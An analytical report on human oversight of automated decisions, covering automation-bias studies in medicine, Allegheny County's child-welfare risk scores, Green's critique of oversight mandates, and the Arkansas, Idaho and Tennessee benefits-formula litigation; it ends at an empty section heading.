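Radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced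 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product did not exist, and a real one that made so many mistakes might soon lose its users' trust, so the drop may not be as large in a clinic.

Training doctors in AI does not eliminate the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, which is more than 12 minutes per case and over 600 times as long as Cigna's doctors took. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored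 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since half of their cases contained no planted error, the loss on the other half was probably closer to 28 points.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions on their own, then saw an AI system's answers and the medical sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported each AI answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. But doctors were more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support in the sources.

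These numbers are small, and a doctor already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more favorably. The result still matters for insurers whose software summarizes a patient's file and links to the passages it used. The links let a reviewer check the summary, but they can also make a mistaken summary more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a related experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

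Some studies report much lower rates, partly because they also count cases in which the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and made 560 assessments with an AI's help. They replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and made the opposite change 29 times. Because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, the 7% does not show how often the experts gave way when it was wrong.

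*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports trial results that allow a rough version of that calculation. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist became less accurate by adopting its error. A hospital could report this as harm in 0.2% of all observations or in 10% of those where the AI was wrong. The first figure is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, so it would poorly predict how the same pathologists would perform with a less accurate tool.

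None of these clinicians was reviewing insurance claims. A claims reviewer often answers an easier question, whether a file meets written criteria, but usually works faster and cannot examine the patient.

### The child-welfare staff who caught a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of real decisions at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that uses public records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a child is to be placed in care outside the home or to be the subject of another call. When the predicted risk of removal from the home reaches 18, the program marks the call as a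 "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

The county later discovered that the program had been reading some of the families' history as zero, so staff had seen wrong scores. Using data on 11,802 calls, the researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff had clearly paid attention to the program, since they investigated 58% of the calls in the top risk group before its introduction and 71% afterwards. But among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, because social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the under-scored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

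The staff did less well with false alarms. They investigated 57% of the calls that the program marked as mandatory by mistake. They investigated 66% of all the calls it marked as mandatory, so they could recognize false alarms to some extent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the office helped. Staff knew what the caller had said, and they had time to open the county's records, where the history that the program had misread was still accurate. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and newer colleagues might not do as well. The researchers could not test these features separately. Many of the faulty scores were only slightly off. A "correct" score here means the one the program should have shown, which is itself only a forecast.

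### Why the results differ

Time explains part of the difference between Allegheny County and Cigna, but the Pakistani doctors had plenty of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the experts defer to the machine more often, although it made the resulting errors larger. Reviewers cannot check anything in one second, and even with twelve minutes, which is enough to check something, they may spend the time reading the machine's reasoning.

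Access to independent information probably matters more. The Allegheny staff had sources that the fault had not affected. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers found no signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments in their clinical notes. Those doctors saw the patients themselves. The researchers did not plant errors, though, so the trial cannot show what the doctors would have done with bad advice.

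The form of the advice may also affect how people respond to it. Allegheny's staff saw only a number, while the Pakistani doctors read fluent diagnostic recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public on an identification task and found that both groups changed their answers most often when the advice supposedly came from a highly confident AI. It also cites research in which the most effective remedies made people verify the output themselves.

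Accountability can make reviewers more or less likely to defer to an algorithm, depending on what they must account for. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and follow machines less. A hotline worker who closes a call about a child in danger, for example, may have to explain why. But people who have to justify only their disagreements with an algorithm will tend to agree with it. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and naviHealth's coordinators had to explain extra days.

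How much effort it takes to override the tool also matters, though a modest barrier doesn't always prevent overrides. The Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to override mandatory flags, but still overrode a third of them. At Cigna, refusing a queued claim took about a second, while approving it on its merits would have meant opening a file, which takes minutes. In Poland, a government program sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but reportedly did so in under 1% of cases. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the clerks deferred to the program, but few programs that predict people's job prospects can be right 99% of the time.

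Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and override the algorithm too often. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, in which people override a program even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Highly trained experts do this most. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers are careful, because stubbornness can produce one just as easily. Snow interviewed front-line public officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred. People may not notice their own deference, so interviews probably understate it.

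### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, believes rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require an official to keep discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

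He argues that none of these works reliably. Any signature satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training. The rules also do harm by reassuring legislators that a flawed tool is safe because a person is watching, so an agency adopts a tool that it should have repaired or abandoned. When the tool injures someone, the employee who failed to override it gets the blame instead of the managers who chose it.

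Green's example is a ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that judges have no reason to use a score if it may only inform decisions they would have reached anyway, because it can improve their sentences only by influencing them.

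Cigna's process fits his argument well. Many states require a doctor to review medical refusals, and Cigna had a doctor sign each one. A former executive said the company's lawyers had considered and approved the idea.

The best reply to Green starts from Allegheny County. If the program had decided alone, every faulty score would have taken effect, but staff prevented many of those errors. Green cites that study as an exception. Much of his other evidence comes from courts, where judges have to predict what a defendant will do and nobody can check the answer at the time. A claims reviewer can often check the relevant facts, such as whether a patient can stand without help. A bad override in court may also put a defendant in jail, whereas if software approves claims automatically and doctors review only the refusals, a bad override makes the insurer pay for something unnecessary. A reviewer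 with mediocre judgement can therefore still protect patients, at some cost to the insurer.

This reply shows that oversight can work, but not that a rule requiring it will make it work. Green would keep human review, but he wants an agency to produce evidence that its form of review works, and to win public approval, before it uses the tool. The remaining dispute is over who has to prove what, and Cigna's record supports Green. PxDx ran for more than a decade before outsiders learned from internal documents how long the reviews took. The same burden of proof would suit newer arrangements that rely on a clinician's decision, including state laws on AI in insurance and WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to screen requests for certain services.

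### A checklist for judging a review

An examiner can answer most of these questions from a payer's system logs and a sample of its files.

1. How many minutes does a reviewer spend on each case? The examiner needs the full range of times, because an average can mislead. If reviewers close nine files in ten after 10 seconds and spend an hour on the tenth, the average is just over six minutes.

2. Which records does the reviewer open? Access logs show whether anyone looked at the patient's chart or only at a summary. If the file contains nothing beyond what the software used, extra minutes will make little difference.

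3. How often do reviewers turn the tool's refusals into approvals, and its approvals into refusals? The examiner should also find out whether they do so in the right cases, for example by slipping files with known errors into the queue. Reviewers who override 40% of the planted errors and 5% of the sound recommendations are using their judgement. Reviewers who override 5% of each are not.

4. Does the reviewer know the field? In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less prone to automation bias, though so small a group gives only a rough estimate. Expertise has limits as well, since even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got most of the wrongly labelled images wrong.

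5. Does the reviewer record a first view before seeing the tool's output? This may not improve accuracy by itself. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But a recorded first view lets the examiner count how often the tool changed a reviewer's mind, and how often for the worse.

6. Who has to justify a departure from the tool? If approving against its advice takes a written explanation and refusing takes a click, the payer has made refusal the easy choice. It can correct this by requiring a reason for each refusal that refers to the patient's own condition. A doctor who has to write even one such sentence cannot sign fifty refusals in ten seconds.

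## Does the formula fit the person? Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Allegheny County's hotline staff could correct a faulty score because the county let them depart from it. In January 2016 Arkansas took that freedom away from the nurses who set home-care hours for elderly and disabled people on Medicaid. A nurse still visited and asked the questions, but a formula turned the answers into weekly hours, and she could not change the result. Idaho had introduced a similar program in 2011 to set yearly care budgets. When staff cannot change the result, people's care depends on how well the formula measures their needs.

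### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

The Arkansas programme, ARChoices, pays for help with tasks such as dressing, bathing and eating, so that people who qualify for a nursing home can stay in their own homes. Until 2013, a nurse asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help each person would get, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide from the lawyers who sued the state. The state then brought in an electronic assessment of more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. In 2016 the state kept the questions but replaced the nurse's decision with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Software follows a flow chart through about 60 of the answers and sorts each person into one of 23 groups. Everyone in a group gets the same number of hours.

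Many answers are scores from 0, for a person who manages alone, to 6, for one who depends on others completely. A small change in one score can greatly change a person's hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flow chart gives a woman 37 hours of help a week if she scores at least 4 ("extensive assistance") on three of four activities: moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, cleaning herself there, and eating. She scores 4, 4, 4 and 2. A year later, the nurse visits when the woman is having a good morning and gives her a 3 ("limited assistance") for getting on and off the toilet. She now has only two 4s, so the formula moves her to a 24-hour group, and she loses nearly two hours of help a day. A nurse with discretion over the hours might have cut one hour a week, or none.

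Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the Arkansas cases, found that scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a few items could cut a person's care by dozens of hours a month. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who began developing such groupings in the 1980s, replied that there will always be problems at the margin. Any system with cut-offs has such problems, but Arkansas chose how many hours separated one group from the next.

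### How many people lost hours

ARChoices had about 8,000 members. According to Legal Aid, a state review in May 2016 found that the formula had cut the hours of 47% of them, or about 4,000 people. The state said many others gained hours, but it gave no figures for how large the cuts or increases were.

Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy, had his paid home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition had not changed, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020). He and other recipients later sued, alleging an average cut of 43%, the same as his own (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

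De Liban told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the formula cut most recipients' care from about eight hours a day to about five. This probably describes people with the highest awards better than it does the typical recipient. Eight hours a day is 56 a week, which was the old maximum for younger recipients, and older ones could get no more than 48. Of the roughly 100 people who sought help from Legal Aid, most had received at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. People who look for a lawyer are not a representative sample, but these cases suggest that the most severely disabled people lost the most.

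### The errors that a trial uncovered

Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90. (The judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claim for lack of standing.) At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to work out Jacobs's group himself from her answers. His result differed from that of the state's software. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored Jacobs's hours.

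The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that this had hurt about 19% of recipients, or roughly 1,500 people. He did not call it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two was close. Still, a state should know which version it is using. The software also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours. Nobody defended this second fault, and the vendor accepted the blame for it.

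The department was poorly equipped to notice either problem. The formula ran to 16 pages, and the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. By De Liban's count, only nine of the 196 people who appealed at one stage before the ruling won, most on procedural grounds. Recipients cannot find a coding fault in software they have never seen, even if they can tell a hearing officer that 32 hours are too few to keep them clean and fed.

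Even if the software had worked perfectly, its results would still have depended on the assessment questions. De Liban says that one assessor recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot was missing. The answer was literally correct but absurd, and the formula had no check to catch it.

### The state's reasons

Arkansas had good reason to change its old system, since nurses using their own discretion may give two people with the same needs very different hours. Officials also said the old system invited favouritism and the new one was "much more objective", according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of favouritism. The formula guarantees the same hours for the same answers, but two nurses can still score the same person differently. De Liban says he found wide differences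 between nurses' scores, while Fries says studies suggest such differences are rare.

The other reason was money. When Arkansas created ARChoices out of two older programmes, it cleared a waiting list of 554 people, and a legislator later asked whether the state was "unfairly punishing" existing members to make room for new ones, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state's budget papers do not settle the question. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement* predicted that the new rules would raise the state's own costs by about $7.5 million in the first full year, mostly because of a higher hourly rate for personal care, and listed no savings from shorter hours. The trade may still have been worthwhile for the people who got in. Luke Mattingly, who ran a local agency for the elderly and disagreed with the cuts, said of applicants waiting for care, "If you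 have zero hours right now, 30 hours still goes a long way." But the state also estimated that care cost an average of $18,170 a year for a member at home and $50,100 for one in an institution, so any cut that drove someone into a nursing home would have cost the public more.

The state also said that federal officials left it no choice. In June 2018, while a court order barred the formula, the state asked the federal agency CMS whether nurses could set the hours again. CMS official George Failla replied that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban called the state's letter to Failla slanted and pointed out that Arkansas nurses had used discretion until 2016 without any federal rule against it.

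Failla's email rules out a simple return to the old system, but it does not show that CMS required these particular hours or a formula without exceptions. Fries recommends that states phase in the changes and leave people some room to adjust the results, and he says Arkansas ignored his advice.

### Seven years of lawsuits

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the state's notice to Jacobs had not properly explained the cut, but it rejected her claim that the system lacked ascertainable standards. The state rewrote its notices and kept the formula.

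In January 2017 seven recipients sued in state court, arguing that Arkansas had adopted the formula without telling the public what it was. On February 7 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours. His order applied only to them, and the state Supreme Court upheld it that November. On May 14, 2018, Griffen ruled that the public notice had been inadequate and barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it was properly adopted. The *Financial Impact Statement* supports his view, since it gives efficiency as the reason for merging the two programmes and does not mention the formula.

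The same week, the state brought the formula back through an emergency rule, which needs no public notice. Griffen suspended that rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience", and held the department in contempt. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court voted five to two to reverse the contempt finding, reasoning that the judge had told the department to adopt a rule and it had done so. The decision made little practical difference by then. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the department had already held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and that Griffen had lifted his ban in October 2018.

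The ban had hurt some of the people it was meant to help. The department maintained that it had no other approved way to assess anyone. By October, more than 2,800 members were overdue for reassessment, though they kept their existing hours. Almost 2,400 applications were also waiting, and those applicants had no hours in the meantime.

Arkansas stopped using the groups in January 2019. Its new method adds up the minutes of help a person needs with each task, which avoids the sharp drops between groups, but it limits what the state will spend on each person. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described a limit of $20,000 a year for people who need help with two of three activities (moving about, eating and using the toilet) and $5,000 for people with lesser needs. Those already receiving more than $30,000 could keep all their care for a year and 95% of it the next. At $18 an hour, the rate the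 state set for personal care in 2016, $20,000 buys about 21 hours a week and $5,000 about five, so a single answer can still take away most of a person's care.

The state also changed its test for who qualified for care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers, reports that the new system found 30% of members ineligible. Three members sued because the state had cut or ended their care while their appeals were pending. In 2023 the state settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*. Each plaintiff received $120,000, and the remaining $100,000 went to legal costs. The state also agreed to continue benefits automatically during a timely appeal unless the member opts out, to give people 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and to change its notices.

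ARChoices members therefore have better protection during an appeal than they had in 2016. But no court decided whether the formula gave people enough hours, and Griffen's ruling would have let the state use it indefinitely once the hearings were over. Recipients' testimony probably did more than the court rulings to end it. The legislator chairing the committee that approved the permanent rule told them that, because of their "intense pressure", this was "not the system we want". Most people who went without care from 2016 to 2018 could not sue for money, because states are generally immune from such claims.

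### Idaho's budget tool

The Arkansas courts dealt mostly with how the state announced and explained its formula, while a federal judge in Idaho looked at how that state had built one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes software that set a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor filled in a six-page inventory of needs and typed the results into a form. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for the other items. Her care plan had to fit within the total.

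When people asked why their budgets had fallen, Idaho called the formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them. The lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula.

Idaho had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 carried identity numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or impossible, including one person's budget of $24 million. In the end the software could use 733 records, or 21%. (The court's own figure, that 66% went unused, seems to leave out the first 1,300.)

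The state argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. The sample may have been large enough, but the state's own analyst found that it substantially underrepresented one region. The court added that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

State staff estimated that the tool gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state replied that the average participant spent less than their budget, and the court answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Before Idaho abolished the practice, staff could also reconsider budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with inadequate budgets were the most likely to ask for a review, so the 62% can't be applied to all budgets, but it does show that human review was correcting many of them.

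The remaining appeals were a poor substitute. A manager could raise a budget only to protect the person's "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Hearing officers could not change a budget. They also refused to let people use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence because a publisher held the copyright. A few points in that booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

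In March 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in violation of due process. It ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) that followed, Idaho admitted no liability but agreed to replace the tool. Until the replacement was ready, each participant would keep their highest budget since July 2011, unless the old tool gave them more. This was a better interim arrangement than Arkansas's because it protected every existing participant while still letting the state calculate budgets for new ones. It also lasted longer than planned. The parties hoped to finish within two years, but Brown and colleagues described the litigation as still going on in 2020.

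Formulas related to the one Arkansas dropped are still in use. In 2025 Nebraska adopted an assessment from interRAI, the research network that designed Arkansas's. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 disabled people there lost funding, while 717 others gained access to services as the state worked through its waiting list. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program announced a lawsuit over the cuts (*Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026).

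### Testing a formula

An examiner can start as Fries did at the trial, by taking a completed assessment, working out the result by hand from the designer's published rules, and comparing it with the software's result. Someone other than the vendor should do this. A fault that affects 19% of recipients will appear in a random sample of 20 files about 98% of the time. One that affects 3% will be absent from a sample of that size more than half the time, so the examiner should also pick files for each diagnosis the formula uses.

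The examiner next compares each person's old and new awards. Arkansas counted how many people lost hours, but the examiner needs to know how much each person lost and whether people with particular conditions lost more. A nurse may have set the old award too high, but if someone's hours fall by 40% and her condition hasn't changed, an assessor should visit her to find out which tasks would go undone. It is best to make these checks before anyone loses care, by running the formula alongside the existing method.

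The examiner should also take real cases and change one answer at a time. If one point removes 13 hours, two trained assessors need to agree on that point reliably, or the gap between the groups is too wide. Hours should not fall when a person gets sicker. De Liban says pneumonia could reduce a person's hours in Arkansas, and Fries denies it. Anyone with access to the software could settle this in an afternoon. A Nebraska mother told News From The States that officials had said her daughter would be in a higher funding tier if she did not live at home. Changing that answer would show whether the state gives a disabled person less because her family looks after her.

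Finally, the examiner should find out what the groups were designed for. The Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017) describes the 23 groups as a way to classify home-care clients by their clinical characteristics and the staff time they are likely to use. Such a classification can show that one group typically needs twice as much help as another, but not whether the right amounts are 20 and 40 hours or 30 and 60. Arkansas chose the hours itself and, according to Legal Aid, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

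## Who looks before benefits stop? Eligibility and debt systems

In Arkansas, a nurse visited before the formula cut anyone's hours. Software that determines whether a person stays in a benefit programme at all can do so before any employee opens the file. Such systems often stop payment by default if records do not match or a letter goes unanswered, and an employee then looks at the case only if the person complains. The fullest record of such a system comes from TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme. A federal judge heard five days of evidence about the system and published 116 pages of findings in August 2024.

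### Four million decisions a year

TennCare covers about 1.7 million people. Until 2019, its computers stored eligibility records but could not make decisions. Deloitte, a consultancy, designed and built their replacement, the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS). TEDS applies rules to data from state and federal agencies and can decide a case without human intervention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the class action A.M.C. v. Smith. This helps many people, because TEDS often approves applications overnight and TennCare renews coverage without asking for anything when its data show that someone still qualifies.

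Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 400,000 applications a year, 100,000 annual renewals a month and another 200,000 checks a month prompted by events such as a birthday or a change of income. That is about four million decisions a year. If 1% were wrong, TennCare would make 40,000 mistakes a year.

When the data are not enough to decide a case, TennCare mails the person a renewal form or a request for documents. If the person doesn't respond, it sends a Notice of Decision ending the coverage. The person has 40 days to appeal, but keeps the coverage in the meantime only by appealing within 20. Someone who never received the letters may learn at the pharmacy that the coverage has ended, as Jeffrey King's family did in September 2019.

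### The categories that TEDS missed

Tennessee has more than 40 eligibility categories, and a person needs to fit only one. People who receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, qualify automatically. Some people who have lost SSI still qualify under rules that ignore part of their income. One rule covers adults who became disabled before 22 and lost SSI because they began drawing Social Security on a parent's record. Another, the Pickle Amendment, covers people who would still get SSI if the yearly cost-of-living increases in their Social Security did not count. A third covers certain disabled widows and widowers.

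The category TennCare uses can decide whether a person is eligible. Suppose, with invented figures, that the income limit is $914 a month and a man disabled since childhood receives $1,300 in Social Security, including $200 from cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI. Under the Pickle rule, TennCare ignores only the $200 and counts the remaining $1,100, which puts him over the limit. He would meet the income limit under the rule for disabled adult children, because TennCare would ignore all of his Social Security.

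This is roughly what happened to Michael Hill. When TennCare moved his records into TEDS in January 2019, the system put him in the Pickle category instead of the one for disabled adult children. It disregarded too little of his income and found him over the limit. His sister appealed in May 2019, and TennCare restored him to the right category in April 2020.

TEDS needed a person's SSI history to apply any of these rules, but often did not have it. For months after the launch, it did not consistently load the criteria that would trigger a Pickle review. TennCare did not properly load the markers for disabled adult children and for widows and widowers until April 2023. Employees could check the incoming data for the missing markers, but did not do so consistently. TennCare could have filled the gap with the forms it mailed, but it did not add a question about past SSI until September 2023.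 Donna Guyton, whose son qualified in two ways, wrote one of them in the margin of a form because a call-centre worker told her to. TennCare still sent a termination notice.

Other faults gave members of the same family different coverage or merged the cases of separate families. TEDS sometimes failed to extend a temporary form of Medicaid to children when it gave it to their parents, so Samantha Turner and her husband kept their coverage while two of their three children lost theirs. DiJuana Davis's family shared an old case number with another family, and TennCare merged the two cases. It then mailed Davis's letters to the wrong address, received no reply, and ended coverage for her and her five children in August 2019. She had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved, and by the time it restored her coverage she was pregnant and could not have the surgery. The court found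 that the operation would have spared her significant complications in the pregnancy.

TennCare had no way to identify the families it had sorted wrongly. It relied on them to appeal or apply again.

### Notices without facts

TEDS assembles each notice from a template, adding standard sentences when certain conditions are met. Every notice included the statement that TennCare had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage" before deciding. The judge ruled that this was untrue and misleading for people whose category TEDS could not reliably assess. The statement also discouraged people from objecting that TennCare had overlooked their category. Hill's sister, for example, read it and believed that TennCare had considered him as a disabled adult child.

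A notice could mislead even when its facts were correct. Guyton's son received one that gave an income limit of $914 for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid you get" but didn't name the kind. His income did exceed $914, so anyone who checked the figures would have concluded that TennCare was right. The mistake was in the category, which the notice left out.

TennCare sent more than 179,000 people notices that cited its entire 95-page set of eligibility rules as legal grounds. Kimberly Hagan, who had the final say on TEDS's design, admitted at trial that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare had a fair excuse at first, because it was still rewriting its rules when TEDS launched. The rules became final in August 2019, but TennCare used the same citation until December 2022. Hagan testified that other system changes had seemed more critical.

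The notices also omitted two ways to regain coverage. A person who returns the missing papers within 90 days of losing coverage can have TennCare reconsider the case and, if they qualify, restore coverage for the gap. A person with good cause for appealing late can ask TennCare to accept the appeal. TennCare left out both deliberately, reasoning that people who knew the deadlines were flexible would miss them and go without coverage while they waited. The concern was plausible, but TennCare had no credible evidence for it, and the court held that both omissions violated due process. From April to December 2023, TennCare granted about 95% of the good-cause requests that reached its lawyers. This suggests that the exception was worth requesting, although staff had already screened those requests, so the figure does not show how others would have fared.

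The plaintiffs did not win every argument about the notices, as they failed to show that TennCare must explain, for each of the 40-odd categories, why a person does not fit it. A much shorter notice could still name the category and the income that TennCare used.

### Appeals closed without a hearing

The right to a fair hearing does not cover people whose only complaint is about a law that changes benefits automatically. TennCare stretched this exception into a policy of screening appeals, called the Valid Factual Dispute policy. A TennCare lawyer read each unresolved appeal and decided whether the person would be entitled to coverage if they were right about what they disputed. If not, TennCare wrote to ask what mistake the person thought it had made. If the person didn't reply, or the reply didn't satisfy the lawyer, TennCare closed the appeal without a hearing and told the person they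 could petition a court.

Turner, for example, told TennCare on her call that she had never received its request for information and that the rest of the family had coverage. "I don't know what you want me to say, we're eligible," she added. She was right, but she could not have known that a fault in TEDS had caused the problem. TennCare closed both children's appeals because it found no valid dispute. Her son Jackson first lost coverage in July 2018 and got it back in February 2020, but TennCare backdated it only to September 2019.

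About 70% of appeals come in by phone. The call-centre worker writes down the reasons, and TennCare does not send the caller a copy, so most people could not check the text a lawyer would use to judge their case.

Call-centre workers were also trained to suggest a new application to people who had missed the appeal deadline, but a new application went back through the same software. Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, received SSI and so qualified automatically. She appealed in June 2019. In September, TennCare closed her appeal under its screen and ended her coverage. She then applied twice and was refused both times. On October 17, a lawyer informed TennCare by letter that she was on SSI. TennCare checked and restored her coverage on November 6. During the two months without coverage, she had avoided treatment that her doctor wanted her to have.

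The court had figures for all timely appeals about terminations and renewals from March 2019 to October 2022.

| Outcome | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved for the person without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| Went to a hearing | 6,706 | 7.6% |
| Withdrawn | 1,502 | 1.7% |
| None of these | 5,767 | 6.5% |

Appeals closed by the screen would fall in the last row, though the court did not say how many of the 5,767 those were. The first row is harder to interpret because it includes people who simply sent in a missing document, and probably others whose appeals were settled when the federal government suspended most Medicaid terminations from March 2020 to April 2023. Still, most people who appealed on time kept or regained their coverage. The court did not establish how many people lost coverage and never appealed.

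### The state's defence

In TennCare's *Defendant's Post-Trial Brief* (2024), the state argued that errors are inevitable in a programme of this size and that it had promptly fixed every systemic flaw it identified. It said that TEDS checks each person against every category in a set order. It attributed the system's mistakes to bad data, worker error or other defects, and said the appeals process caught them. In Caudill's case, the state blamed data from the Social Security Administration. It also pointed out that fewer than half of the class representatives had testified, and that no witness said they had decided not to appeal because of what the notices left out.

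Judge Waverly Crenshaw did not accept that TennCare had considered a category when its software lacked the data needed to find anyone eligible in it. He also held that the errors of TEDS and of the workers were TennCare's own. He called the state's response "lethargic". TennCare began double-checking SSI records with the federal government in 2020, more than a year after the launch, and took until 2023 to load the markers and change the forms.

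The argument about witnesses is weaker than it looks, because people can hardly testify that they gave up a right for lack of information if they still do not know that they had it. The state is on firmer ground about scale. Nobody at the trial measured how often TEDS was wrong. WKMS (2024), a public radio station, reported the plaintiffs' claim that the flaws cost about 250,000 children their coverage, but the judge made no such finding, and he wrote that the system works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. He also excluded the plaintiffs' expert on disability access as unreliable. Of the fifteen questions before him he decided nine at least partly for the plaintiffs. (His introduction lists ten, but his analysis of the tenth goes the state's way.)

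TennCare usually backdated coverage after correcting a mistake, and it relied heavily on this practice at trial. But backdating only pays for care that a person received anyway, so it did not help with Davis's cancelled operation.

### More than two years without a final remedy

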